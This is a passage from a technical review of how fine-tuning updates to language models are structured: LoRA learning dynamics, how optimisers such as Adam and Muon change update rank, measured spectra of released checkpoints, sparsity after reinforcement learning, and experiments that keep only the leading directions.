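LoRA restores the assumption of small initialisation, because the product of its two thin matrices starts at zero. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2025), the closest thing to an exact theory of fine-tuning, analyses this case for a two-layer linear network whose weight matrices multiply to give the old target exactly. These weights are frozen, and each layer gets an adapter BA, where A starts with random entries of size α. Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size approaches zero.

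The theory's main theorem assumes that the new target differs from the old one by a rank-one matrix, σuvᵀ, and that u and v are a matching pair of singular vectors of the old target. Under these assumptions, training has two phases.

1. In the alignment phase the adapters are tiny. The component that points along the required direction grows exponentially and everything else stays small, so the adapters turn towards that direction before they change the output much.
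2. In the convergence phase the loss falls exponentially until it reaches a floor. The floor comes from the alignment error left over from the first phase, and it is lower for smaller α.

The length of both phases is proportional to 1/(σσ_W), where σ_W is the larger of the two layers' pretrained singular values along the direction of the change. The error reaches each layer's adapter through the other layer, so the adapter on the layer with the smaller singular value grows faster and makes most of the change. The update can therefore end up mostly in one layer even when the task looks symmetric.

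When the difference has several modes, Xu, Min and colleagues can track each one separately if the adapters start aligned with them. How fast a mode is learned again depends on the product of its change and its pretrained singular value. For example, a change of strength 1 along a direction with pretrained strength 5 (product 5) is learned before a change of strength 4 along a direction with pretrained strength 0.5 (product 2). LoRA's bias toward features common in pretraining looks like the same effect, but nobody has shown that the two have the same cause.

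Under the assumption about u and v, the new task can strengthen or weaken connections that the old network already made, but it cannot connect an old input direction to a different output direction. A backdoor seems to need such a new connection, because it attaches new behaviour to a trigger. Outside the linear model, Xu, Min and colleagues trained an adapter on the last layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The adapter's singular vectors lined up with the target directions within the first hundred steps, and smaller starting values gave lower training loss.

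### Loss, data and nonlinearity

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, has no fixed target matrix. It keeps falling as the probability of the correct token rises, so the error shrinks without reaching zero at any finite weights. When the data are not whitened, the gradient is multiplied by the covariance of the inputs, and directions in which the inputs vary more receive larger gradients. The covariance distorts the part of the gradient that would otherwise be a multiple of the layer itself, so the idle directions in the 2r theorem no longer shrink together.

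*Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that these changes have a limited effect on the theory's conclusions. It extends the theory to two-layer networks with a smooth nonlinear function between the layers. Only the first layer is trained, starting from small orthogonal weights, on whitened inputs with squared error. For a network with K outputs, the paper proves that each step of gradient descent changes the first layer by only a bounded amount outside a fixed 2K-dimensional subspace. The bound depends on how far the gradient's leading directions have turned since training began and on the size of its (K + 1)th singular value. Outside the subspace, the weights only shrink in the linear theorem, but here they can also change in other small ways.

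The theory fits better when the activation function is smooth. In networks with 32 inputs and four classes, the middle 24 directions of the first layer moved much less with the smooth function ELU than with ReLU, which has a kink at zero. Many language models use smooth functions such as GELU or SiLU, so they are the more favourable case in this respect.

Xu, Yaras and colleagues then tested deeper networks without the other assumptions, training them with cross-entropy loss on unwhitened data in small random batches. The predicted subspace still accounted for most of the change in each layer, although less with Adam and Muon than with gradient descent plus momentum. They also trained a network confined to the predicted subspace to classify images of clothing. With 20 directions in layers 784 wide, it matched the unrestricted network almost exactly, while a network confined to 20 random directions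 got stuck at a much worse solution.

All the layers analysed in these experiments started from small orthogonal weights. One experiment used a pretrained image model, but it analysed only a new classifier added on top of the pretrained layers. The experiments therefore did not test whether the theory holds for large pretrained weights, though they show that the loss, the data and smooth nonlinearities would probably not make it fail in fine-tuning.

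### How many directions one batch can contain

A real gradient comes from a batch of text, and this puts a limit on its rank that holds for any network. During training, each token i delivers an input vector xᵢ to a weight matrix and sends back an error vector δᵢ, which measures how the loss responds to the matrix's output for that token. The gradient is the sum

δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δₙxₙᵀ.

*Backward Lens* (2024) shows that each token contributes a rank-one term to the gradient of a weight matrix, so n tokens give a gradient of rank at most n. One step of plain gradient descent on a 50-token prompt therefore gives an update of rank at most 50.

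At normal batch sizes, this limit barely restricts the rank of the update. A batch of 32 examples with 500 tokens each has 16,000 tokens, more than the width of most weight matrices, and the next batch brings new ones. The error signals can also span very many directions. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) measured the gradient at the output of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. This gradient has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Fewer than 1,000 directions captured 70% of it, but capturing 99.9% took up to 30,000 directions at a batch size of 500,000 tokens. This is the gradient of the model's outputs, not of a weight matrix, but one might expect ΔW to have a similar shape, with a concentrated part and a very long tail.

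The gradients of adapters are not extremely concentrated either. In *Train High, Ship Low*, Li, Ju and Voigt (2026) compressed the gradients of rank-64 LoRA adapters during training on reasoning puzzles. Keeping the equivalent of one direction per matrix preserved 13% of the energy, and keeping the equivalent of eight preserved 66%. Their method carries the discarded parts over into the next step, which spreads the energy somewhat more evenly across directions.

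### Adam can turn a low-rank gradient into a full-rank step

Most fine-tuning uses Adam or a close variant. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. At the first step both averages contain a single gradient g, so the result is g/|g|, the sign of g. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses this to compute the first step of a fine-tuning run from the signs of the gradient.

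Taking the sign of each entry in a matrix can greatly increase its rank. Let the gradient be the 1000 × 1000 matrix with entries i − j + 1/2. It has rank two because it is the difference of two rank-one matrices, one depending only on the row and the other only on the column. Its sign matrix has +1 on and below the diagonal and −1 above it. Subtracting each row of the sign matrix from the next leaves every row after the first with a 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first row still starts with 1, so the rows are independent and the sign matrix has full rank.

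The softer measures change little. Taking signs raises the strict rank from 2 to 1000 and the threshold count from 2 to 100, but it raises the stable rank only from about 2 to about 2.5. The singular values of the sign matrix are 1/sin(π(2k − 1)/2000) for k from 1 to 1000, and the two largest hold 81% of the energy.

Noise is a bigger problem, because taking signs makes small entries as large as big ones. Suppose a 1000 × 1000 gradient equals 1 in a 100 × 100 block and contains random noise of size 0.001 everywhere else. Its stable rank is about 1. Taking signs raises the noise to size 1 too and the stable rank to about 84. Over many steps, the block adds up while the noise partly cancels. If the noise is independent from step to step, the sum of 100 such steps has a stable rank of about 2, but roughly 800 of its singular values still exceed the threshold count's cutoff. A consistent signal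 can therefore remain a strong direction under Adam, even though many weaker directions make the total update nearly full-rank.

*In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) shows that Adam's later steps do not reduce to sign methods with momentum, since Adam's averages preserve more of the gradient's shape. These steps can still have higher rank than the gradient, whereas steps of plain gradient descent have the same rank as the gradient. Momentum adds up past gradients, so after t steps with gradients of rank k its rank can reach tk. *Bi-Phase Training* (2026) bounds the rank of an Adam step by the rank of the averaged gradient times the rank of the matrix of scaling factors that Adam applies to it. The scaling matrix can have full rank even when the averaged squares have rank one, because Adam adds a small constant to each square root and then takes the reciprocal of each sum, which breaks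 the rank-one structure.

Li, Ju and Voigt prove that Adam turns a stream of rank-one gradients into full-rank steps, except in special cases. They simulated Adam on a 1024 × 64 matrix with random rank-one gradients of very uneven size. From the third step on, each step had full rank, 64, and the best single direction held only 20–40% of its energy. The simulation used artificial gradients and measured individual steps, so these numbers do not carry over to the total update of a fine-tuned model. The common variant AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which adds a small multiple of the full-rank pretrained matrix to ΔW.

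### Muon learns every mode at once

Muon, a newer optimiser, averages past gradient matrices and then pushes all the nonzero singular values of the result towards the same value. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version called spectral gradient descent, which has no momentum and sets those singular values exactly to one. In a two-layer linear network started near zero, both gains of every mode grow at the same constant rate, so a mode's strength at time t is t² until it reaches its final value. Modes with final strengths of 0.25, 1 and 4 all have equal strength at time 0.5, and they finish at times 0.5, 1 and 2. The weakest mode therefore finishes first, whereas under gradient descent it finishes last.

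Dragutinović and colleagues trained linear networks on a task whose underlying structure has rank four. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent found a hidden layer of approximately rank four and handled unseen combinations of inputs and outputs. Spectral gradient descent fitted the training data equally well, but its solution had a much higher effective rank with a heavy tail, and it failed on the unseen combinations. The low-rank bias therefore comes from gradient descent with small initial weights rather than from deep networks as such. Fine-tuning a model with Muon could produce an update with a flatter singular value spectrum than fine-tuning on the same data with another optimiser.

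A flatter spectrum does not necessarily mean that the weaker directions matter. When Li, Ju and Voigt compressed individual optimiser steps to a few directions, training with Muon collapsed in every run. With Lion, an optimiser that uses only signs, the same compression reached 63.2% accuracy on a puzzle task with four attempts allowed, nearly matching the 63.7% from their method of compressing the gradient.

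### Fine-tuning in a few dimensions

Before LoRA, experiments on "intrinsic dimension" had already suggested that fine-tuning needs very little freedom. The method freezes the pretrained weights θ₀ and trains only a short vector z:

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where P is a fixed random matrix that spreads the few numbers in z over all the weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of z that reaches a chosen share, typically 90%, of the performance of full fine-tuning. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied this method to language models in 2020 and found that it was far smaller than the number of weights. Hu and colleagues cited that result as a motivation for LoRA.

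But a low intrinsic dimension does not imply a low-rank update. If z has only one entry, every possible update is a multiple of one fixed random pattern, and for each weight matrix that pattern is a random matrix of full rank. The experiments showed that fine-tuning could succeed within a small set of possible updates, but not that those updates, or the ones that unrestricted training finds, had low rank.

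Experiments with deep adapters are closer to the theory. Yaras and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to score how similar two sentences are. Each ΔW was a product of three full-size square matrices, so its rank was not restricted. The trained updates still had very low rank, and their leading directions stayed roughly the same through training. A compressed version with a maximum rank of eight used fewer than eight directions in many layers and none at all in most, while ordinary LoRA used all eight in every layer. Balzano and colleagues use these results to connect linear networks with practice.

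The BERT results show that the bias of deep linear networks survives inside a nonlinear model trained with Adam, and that a low-rank update was enough for this task. Balzano and colleagues also take them as a sign that full fine-tuning is highly compressible, which the experiment doesn't quite support. It writes ΔW as a product of three matrices, which builds a deep linear network into every update, and such a product is biased towards a few directions by itself. Ordinary full fine-tuning adjusts each weight matrix directly.

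### What to expect of a real update

For full fine-tuning with Adam, the theory suggests that if the new behaviour requires the same few changes in batch after batch, those changes should appear in ΔW as a few strong directions, well above a noise baseline. It does not predict the number of these directions or their share of the energy, since both depend on a difference between tasks that nobody can write down for a language model.

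The theory also does not explain the tail. Large pretrained weights, Adam, random batches, weight decay and rounding can each produce one, but how much each contributes is unknown. The tail is not necessarily noise, since the two weak directions in the two-layer calculation with a rank-one change of task were part of the exact solution.

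## Measured spectra of fine-tuning updates

The first well-known papers to measure real updates emphasised the long tail of the spectrum and described the updates as high-rank. More recent papers apply several rank measures to the same matrices and find that the updates are both high-rank and concentrated.

### Early reports of high-rank updates

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) measured the 90% energy rank of the weight updates to Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, over up to 20 billion tokens of further training on code. At the earliest checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens, this rank was already 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA update, or roughly 160 to 1,600 directions out of 4,096 for a LoRA rank of 16. It grew as training went on. It was higher in the blocks that process each token separately than in the attention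 matrices, and lower in the first and last layers than in the middle ones.

Biderman and colleagues also examined one 4096 × 4096 attention matrix. The pretrained matrix needed about 2,000 directions to reach 90% of its energy, and the spectrum of the update had a similar shape. Adding weak random noise to a weight matrix produced similar spectra, so they concluded that the fine-tuned matrix was not extraordinary. A random matrix of this size needs about 2,090 directions, so the pretrained matrix is itself close to the noise baseline on this measure. Pretrained weights contain a great deal of structure, so a 90% energy rank close to that of noise can't show that an update has none.

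Biderman and colleagues cautioned that full fine-tuning may find a high-rank solution even where a low-rank one exists, and that they had measured only continued pretraining, which uses far more text than ordinary fine-tuning. They left open whether instruction tuning, which trains a model on example instructions and answers, would give updates of lower rank.

The next report concerned preference training and reinforcement learning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released checkpoints from before and after this stage of training. They computed the average rank of the updates for four models, each trained with a different method:

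| Model | Method | Average rank, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B | DPO | 99.8% |
| Eurus 7B | PRIME, which also rewards intermediate steps | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO, which compares several answers to one prompt | 99.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | KTO, which uses answers labelled good or bad | 99.2% |

In a larger set of models, between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning changes a small subset of the weights, but that the update to each matrix is nearly full-rank.

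These two findings are compatible because a matrix of mostly zeros can still have full rank. Changing 4% of the entries in a 4096 × 4096 matrix changes about 164 entries per row on average. If the positions and values of those changes are unrelated, the update almost always has full rank.

A high rank also does not mean that training learned many separate things. In *HYPERADAPT*, Gurung and Campbell (2025) describe a method that freezes a pretrained matrix W₀ and learns one multiplier for each of its rows and columns. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, that is 8,192 trainable numbers, as many as LoRA uses at rank one, yet the resulting updates were nearly full-rank in many layers. On a set of language tasks, the scaling method averaged 86.9 points, against 85.0 for rank-one LoRA and 87.8 for a LoRA with eight times as many trainable numbers. In the extreme case, multiplying every row by 1.1 gives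 the update ΔW = 0.1 W₀, which has the same rank as W₀ although a single number describes it.

### Five measures on the same updates

The most thorough measurements come from Altaf, who trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, and compared every update with noise on five measures. The first runs used ordinary instruction tuning on 10,000 examples, the case that Biderman and colleagues had left open. Altaf then confirmed that almost all the weights had changed.

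The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned Qwen model. Each value is a share of the maximum rank, averaged over the model's attention and feed-forward matrices.

| Measure | Update | Random noise | Update below noise by | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count (1%) | 97.3% | 99.6% | 2% | 97.6% |
| Entropy effective rank | 81.6% | 92.8% | 12% | 84.6% |
| 90% energy rank | 54.1% | 71.6% | 24% | 59.0% |
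| Participation ratio | 38.1% | 75.4% | 49% | 53.7% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% | 78% | 17.8% |

The first and last rows come from the same singular values, but the instruction-tuning update looks almost indistinguishable from noise in the first row and is 4.5 times below noise in the last. Altaf started the project with the impression that the first row gives on its own. On average, the top direction holds 4.2% of the update's energy, compared with 0.6% for noise, but most of the energy is in the tail.

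The averages combine matrices of different shapes. In the attention query matrices, which are 896 × 896, the update has a stable rank of about 29, compared with about 226 for a random matrix of the same shape.

These results reconcile the earlier reports with the idea that updates are concentrated. Biderman and colleagues used the 90% energy rank, which is also high for instruction tuning, at 54% of the maximum for Qwen and 44% for SmolLM2. Mukherjee and colleagues counted directions above a cutoff they don't give. The usual default is far below 1% of the largest singular value, so their count should be at least as insensitive as the one in the table. Altaf shows how much the cutoff matters. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the largest singular value moves the Qwen update from 2% below noise to 18% below.

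Without the top direction of each matrix, the stable rank is 12.6% of the maximum for the updates and 44% for noise, so a single outlying direction doesn't explain the updates' low stable rank. The updates are also more concentrated on average than the pretrained weights, which are a stricter baseline than noise. Exceptions include the last matrix of each feed-forward block in Qwen, where the update and the weights are about equally concentrated.

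Altaf trained without weight decay and kept the weights in fp32, so neither weight decay nor rounding in storage can have produced the tail in these runs. The experiments don't distinguish between the remaining possible causes.

### Instructions, Wikipedia, code and scrambled text

Altaf also trained both models on three other kinds of text, because concentration in an instruction-tuned model is evidence about instruction tuning only if other training data gives a different result. The three were Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with the words shuffled within each document. The optimiser settings and number of tokens stayed the same. Shuffling keeps the words and their frequencies but removes nearly everything else a language model could learn.

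| Training data | Qwen: stable rank | Qwen: energy in top direction | SmolLM2: stable rank | SmolLM2: energy in top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 9.7% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| Wikipedia | 9.3% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| Python code | 9.4% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 4.2% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 21.0% |
| Random noise | 43.6% | 0.6% | 35.4% | 0.5% |

On Qwen, the instruction, Wikipedia and code updates have practically the same spectra. On SmolLM2, the Wikipedia update is the most concentrated, followed by the instruction update and then the code update. These differences are much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Neither model's instruction update stands out from the updates produced by ordinary language modelling.

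No control can match the instruction runs in every respect. Python files are long, so the code runs took fewer than half as many training steps for the same number of tokens. When Altaf gave them as many steps as the instruction runs, which meant about 2.6 times as much text, their updates became even less concentrated, at 11.4% on Qwen and 4.2% on SmolLM2. The spectrum therefore depends on the amount of training as well as the content of the training data. The instruction runs also learned only from the answers, while the other runs learned from every token.

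Scrambled text gave the most concentrated updates, which suggests that concentration isn't a sign that a model has learned something coherent. Altaf tested whether the update mainly pushes the output towards frequent words. In the later layers, the top direction of the scrambled-text update lined up with word frequency, but so did the top directions of the instruction and code updates, so this alone doesn't explain the difference. The result fits the theoretical expectation that a change needed in every batch will add up to a strong direction. Learning to stop relying on word order could be such a change, but nobody has tested that, and Altaf ran the scrambled-text experiment only once per model.

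Two updates can have similar spectra and still point in different directions. Altaf compared the 16 leading output directions of each update, using a score that is 1 when two sets span the same subspace and about 0.02 to 0.04 for random sets. On SmolLM2, two runs on different samples of the same kind of data scored between 0.34 and 0.51, while runs on different kinds of data scored 0.12 or 0.13. On Qwen the gap was smaller, with scores of 0.26–0.32 for the same kind of data and 0.20–0.22 for different kinds. The data therefore affects an update's directions more than how concentrated the update is. This makes the directions more useful to an auditor than the rank, although even runs on different kinds of data overlap far more than random sets would.

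### Real and half-swapped preferences

Preference training allows a stricter control, because one can remove the preference signal without changing the text. Altaf applied DPO to the instruction-tuned Qwen model with 10,000 pairs of answers, then repeated the training after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which left no net preference in the data. On held-out pairs, the first model favoured the better answer 65% of the time, compared with 51% for the control, which is about chance.

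The two updates were nearly identical in shape, so the spectrum did not show whether the model had learned a preference. Their stable ranks were 5.3% of the maximum with real preferences and 5.5% with half-swapped ones, and they were the same size. Their leading directions overlapped by 0.27, compared with 0.28 for two DPO runs with real preferences.

The form of the DPO loss offers a possible reason. At the start of training, the model is identical to its frozen reference copy, and the gradient for one pair is

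−(β/2) · (∇ log π(preferred) − ∇ log π(rejected)),

where β sets how strongly the loss reacts to a difference from the reference. Swapping the labels reverses the sign and changes nothing else. Both runs therefore begin by adding up the same matrices with different signs, and Adam's averages of squared gradients are blind to the sign. If the preference that the pairs have in common is weak compared with the variation between them, the two sums will have similar spectra.

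The preference signal in this experiment was weak. The average training loss with real labels was 0.69, barely below DPO's starting value of 0.693, although a second run reached 74% on held-out pairs. The control also shares the unswapped half of its pairs with the original, so some agreement in direction is unavoidable. Stronger preference training or a larger model might have a clearer effect on the update. But a claim that preference training has a characteristic spectrum needs a control like this one.

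### Released models

Altaf's own runs used a few million tokens, far fewer than companies use to train their released models, so Altaf also measured thirteen official pairs of checkpoints with up to eight billion weights. Seven pairs compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version. Three compare successive training stages of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, and three compare a base model with a model specialized for code or mathematics. The table shows seven of the thirteen pairs.

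| Released pair | Size of update relative to weights | Threshold count | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 8.4% | 98.0% | 8.2% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base to instruct | 7.8% | 99.0% | 28.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% | 96.9% | 5.1% | 43.2% |
| OLMo 2 1B, base to SFT | 9.8% | 93.9% | 8.0% | 33.6% |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 0.4% | 90.8% | 1.2% | 33.6% |
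| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 92.2% | 1.3% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B against its base | 156% | 99.0% | 20.0% | 43.2% |

In all thirteen pairs, the threshold count is above 90% of the maximum, and the stable rank is 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. Depending on the pair, an average matrix has 22 to 243 directions stronger than any that a random matrix with the same energy would have. The pattern from the small runs therefore also holds for released models.

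The size of the effect varies a good deal and does not reliably distinguish instruction tuning from other fine-tuning. The update for one code model is more concentrated than the update for the instruct version of the same base model, but the updates for two other specialized models are less concentrated than those for the corresponding instruct versions. The update for the official instruct version of Qwen2.5-0.5B is much less concentrated than the one for Altaf's instruction-tuned version of the same base, and Altaf could not identify why.

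The last two OLMo stages show the most extreme concentration in the table, but they are also the least reliable evidence. Their updates are tiny, and 39% and 52% of the entries are exactly zero. Only 13% and 3% of the directions are stronger than rounding alone could produce. Most of the directions in a threshold count of over 90% may therefore come from rounding, while the low stable rank reflects a few real directions on top of it. Mukherjee and colleagues also measured updates from preference training and reinforcement learning between bf16 models, so some of the directions behind their ranks of over 99% may come from rounding too.

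Altaf checked the OLMo checkpoints and found that the SFT model is unrelated to the main released base model, which an auditor would naturally compare it with. The cosine similarity between their weights is 0.00, whereas it is normally above 0.99 between a model and its fine-tuned descendant. The real parent is a checkpoint from late in pretraining that the developers published separately. Subtracting the wrong base gives a stable rank of 7.7% and subtracting the right one gives 8.0%, so a plausible spectrum is not evidence that one model came from the other. The cosine similarity reveals the mistake and takes little compute.

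### The rank of the whole matrix

Some researchers measure the rank of W before and after fine-tuning, instead of the rank of ΔW. Wu and colleagues (2025) did this for several released models and found that post-training hardly changes the entropy effective rank of W. They took this as evidence that post-training is superficial and mostly adjusts the style of a model's answers.

Altaf reproduced the measurement and added a random update of the same size as a control. For Qwen3-0.6B, real post-training changed the effective rank of W by 0.13%. The random update changed it by only 0.5%, but reduced the base model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. The effective rank of W can therefore stay nearly the same whether an update improves the model or badly damages it.

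In a further test, Altaf gave the random update exactly the same singular values as the real one and randomised only its directions. The score fell to 5.8%, compared with 64.5% for the assistant produced by the real update. An update's effect depends on its directions, which no rank measure captures.

### Unchanged weights after reinforcement learning

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning updates have high rank but leave most weights unchanged. They attributed the unchanged weights to the training data, because a model that trains on its own answers, or on answers close to them, needs little adjustment. In their experiments, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL term from the objective made almost no difference. When they retrained two models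 with the previously unchanged weights frozen, they obtained nearly the same final weights and slightly better test scores.

Zhu and colleagues agree that there is a pattern but explain the unchanged weights differently. Using a test suited to bf16, they found that RLVR leaves 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. Most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, which would not have happened if the unchanged weights had received no gradient. Those weights were receiving gradients, but the resulting changes were too small to alter their stored values.

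Rounding erases small changes, which accounts for much of the sparsity, but it doesn't explain why updates consistently favor the same positions. Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR models trained from the same base on different data with different algorithms. For pairs of models, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in either. In the layer they examined, this ratio was between 0.55 and 0.60 depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for random positions. The changed weights formed stripes along particular rows and columns, which appeared early in training and stayed in place as more weights changed.

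The bias comes from the coordinates of the pretrained weights. In two layers of another model, Zhu and colleagues rotated the internal coordinates of the attention matrices without changing the network's function. After training, the overlap with an unrotated run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high in the others. Such a rotation can make a sparse matrix dense without changing its singular values, so a matrix's sparsity, unlike its rank, depends on the coordinates used to write it.

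### What "off-principal" refers to

In their paper's title, Zhu and colleagues claim that RLVR learns "off the principals". These are the principal directions of the pretrained matrix W₀, not of ΔW. The update can still have leading directions of its own, so the claim doesn't contradict the concentration that Altaf measured.

Zhu and colleagues identify "principal weights" in three steps:

1. Compute the SVD of W₀.
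2. Keep only its strongest few directions and multiply them back into a matrix.
3. Mark the positions where this simplified matrix has its largest entries.

RLVR changed the weights at those positions less often than chance would predict, and weights of small magnitude more often. The second result is partly another effect of rounding.

An update can be as concentrated as possible and still avoid the principal directions of W₀. Suppose W₀ is a diagonal matrix with entries 1000, 999, 998 and so on down to 1, and training raises the last entry from 1 to 1.5. Then ΔW has a single nonzero entry, so its rank is one on every measure, but it lies entirely in the weakest direction of W₀. An update can also have full strict rank and be largest along the principal directions, as when this W₀ is multiplied by 1.1.

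Zhu and colleagues also compared the singular values and leading directions of W before and after training. RLVR barely changed either, while SFT changed both much more. Update size may explain part of this difference. A theorem they cite bounds the rotation of the leading directions by the largest singular value of ΔW divided by the gap between neighbouring singular values of W₀. A small update of any shape will therefore leave the leading directions almost in place, and reinforcement learning updates tend to be small. In the OLMo 2 example, the reinforcement learning stage changed the weights by 0.3% of their size and the SFT stage by 9.8%. One of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons matched the two models on mathematics scores, but this does not control for update size.

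Their training experiments give better evidence that the location of the changes matters. When they froze the weights that were both principal and large and trained the remaining 70% or so, reinforcement learning followed nearly the same course as when they trained all the weights. Training only the principal half of the weights gave the worst result of the options tested. In their tests of PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts along the leading directions of W₀, it was no better than ordinary LoRA for RLVR and often collapsed at high learning rates.

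### Intruder dimensions

LoRA can alter the leading directions of W in a way that full fine-tuning rarely does. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of W before and after each kind of training. They call a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix an "intruder dimension" if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the pretrained matrix is below a chosen threshold. A vector can be unlike all the pretrained singular vectors even though they form a complete set of directions, because in 4,096 dimensions a vector with an equal share of each direction has a cosine of only 1/64 with any one of them.

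For each weight matrix, Shuttleworth and colleagues counted intruders among the ten strongest singular vectors. They studied RoBERTa, a small model, on six classification tasks, and Llama models that others had fine-tuned on code, mathematics or instructions. LoRA produced intruders in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never did, and neither did LoRA at rank 2048 on the mathematics data. Higher learning rates also led to more intruders. Their most direct illustration of how intruders arise adds a random rank-one matrix to W. If the singular value of the added matrix is larger than any in W, the sum gains a leading singular vector that resembles none of the old ones.

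ΔW can be highly concentrated even when full fine-tuning produces no intruders. This happens if its leading directions are weaker than those of W, or if they run along directions that W already has. The absence of intruders is therefore compatible with Altaf's measurements.

Intruders appear to cause forgetting, which Shuttleworth and colleagues measured as the rise in a model's loss on text like its pretraining data. Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting. To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers shrank the strongest one in each matrix. In one Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics with LoRA at rank 256, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking a neighbouring pretrained direction instead made forgetting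 worse. At rank 16, however, the same reduction in intruders lowered test accuracy by 15%.

LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning in most single-task comparisons, despite its intruder dimensions. But when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, LoRA forgot more, because each task added new intruder dimensions.

The contrast between full fine-tuning and LoRA is weaker for code. Shuttleworth and colleagues found similar numbers of intruder dimensions with both methods in Llama-2-7B models trained on programming instructions when they looked beyond the ten strongest singular vectors. They suggest that full fine-tuning has to change the matrices more for code because it is so different from ordinary text.

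Shuttleworth and colleagues also measured ΔW directly in RoBERTa, using the entropy effective rank. Full fine-tuning gave values above 400, out of a maximum of 768. LoRA with rank 768, which does not limit the rank of the update, gave a value above 100 with the usual scaling of the adapter and below 50 with a weaker scaling. This fits the theory of deep linear networks, which predicts that updates formed as a product of matrices, as in LoRA, are biased towards a few directions.

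## Experiments that keep only the leading directions

A spectrum shows how strong each direction in an update is, but not how much it affects the model's behaviour. Researchers measure that effect by keeping only some of the directions and testing the edited model. After reinforcement learning, a single direction per matrix can reproduce most of the improvement, but only if researchers also strengthen that direction. The same method has reproduced less of the improvement from supervised fine-tuning.

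### One direction per matrix after reinforcement learning

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, took models that had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning and replaced the update to each matrix with its strongest piece, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. They rescaled this piece to the size of the full update:

W = W₀ + α · σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, with α = √(energy of ΔW) / σ₁.

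Across several training algorithms and models with up to 32 billion weights, these rank-one models averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy.

The paper's abstract describes this as recovering over 99% of the performance gains. That overstates the result, because the ratio compares total accuracies and a model can solve many of the problems before training starts. Qwen3-8B-Base, for example, scored 78.5% on GSM8K after 5% of its reinforcement learning and 94.4% at the end, so the barely trained model would already reach 83% by this measure. The share of the improvement recovered is more informative. In another experiment, a smaller model learned a simple form of poker by playing against itself, and its win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 3% early in training to 65% at the end. The rank-one version won 62% of its games, recovering about 95% of that improvement.

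A rank-one update can only add a multiple of one fixed vector, u₁, to a layer's output. That may be enough if reinforcement learning mostly changes how a model begins its answers. To test this, Cai and colleagues had a model with only the rank-one update write the first 20 tokens of each solution, roughly one sentence, and had the base model write the rest. The base model came close to the accuracy of the fully trained model.

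### What the rescaling does

The factor α is the square root of the update's stable rank. In the reinforcement learning updates, the top direction accounted for an average of 19.3% of the update's norm (the square root of its energy), so α was about 5.

Without rescaling, the single piece would reproduce the full update's response to inputs along v₁ exactly, because the other pieces ignore such inputs, but it would lose the response to everything else. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, note that the unscaled direction would have little effect, since the tail holds nearly all the energy. The rescaled piece responds about five times as strongly along v₁ as the trained model did. The experiment therefore shows that one strengthened direction can produce the behaviour, but not that the trained model relies on that direction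 alone.

Two further tests from Cai and colleagues suggest that it doesn't. They varied the strength of the direction and found that accuracy rose quickly and peaked when the direction's norm was about 70% of the full update's, far above its original 19%. They also tested other strong directions one at a time. Each was less effective than the top one, but several still improved reasoning substantially, so several directions probably contribute to the improvement in the fully trained model.

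*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids much of this difficulty by testing models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. It splits the updates to one group of matrices into their top four directions and the rest, apparently at their original strength, and tests each part separately. For one model, the top four directions kept nearly all the improvement, while the rest alone performed worse than the model before training on five of six benchmarks. For another model, the rest alone also gave some improvement. On one benchmark, that model's success rate was 62.4% before training, 81.6% with the full update, 81.2% with the top four directions and 65.2% with the rest. On another, the rest alone gave about 60% of the improvement.

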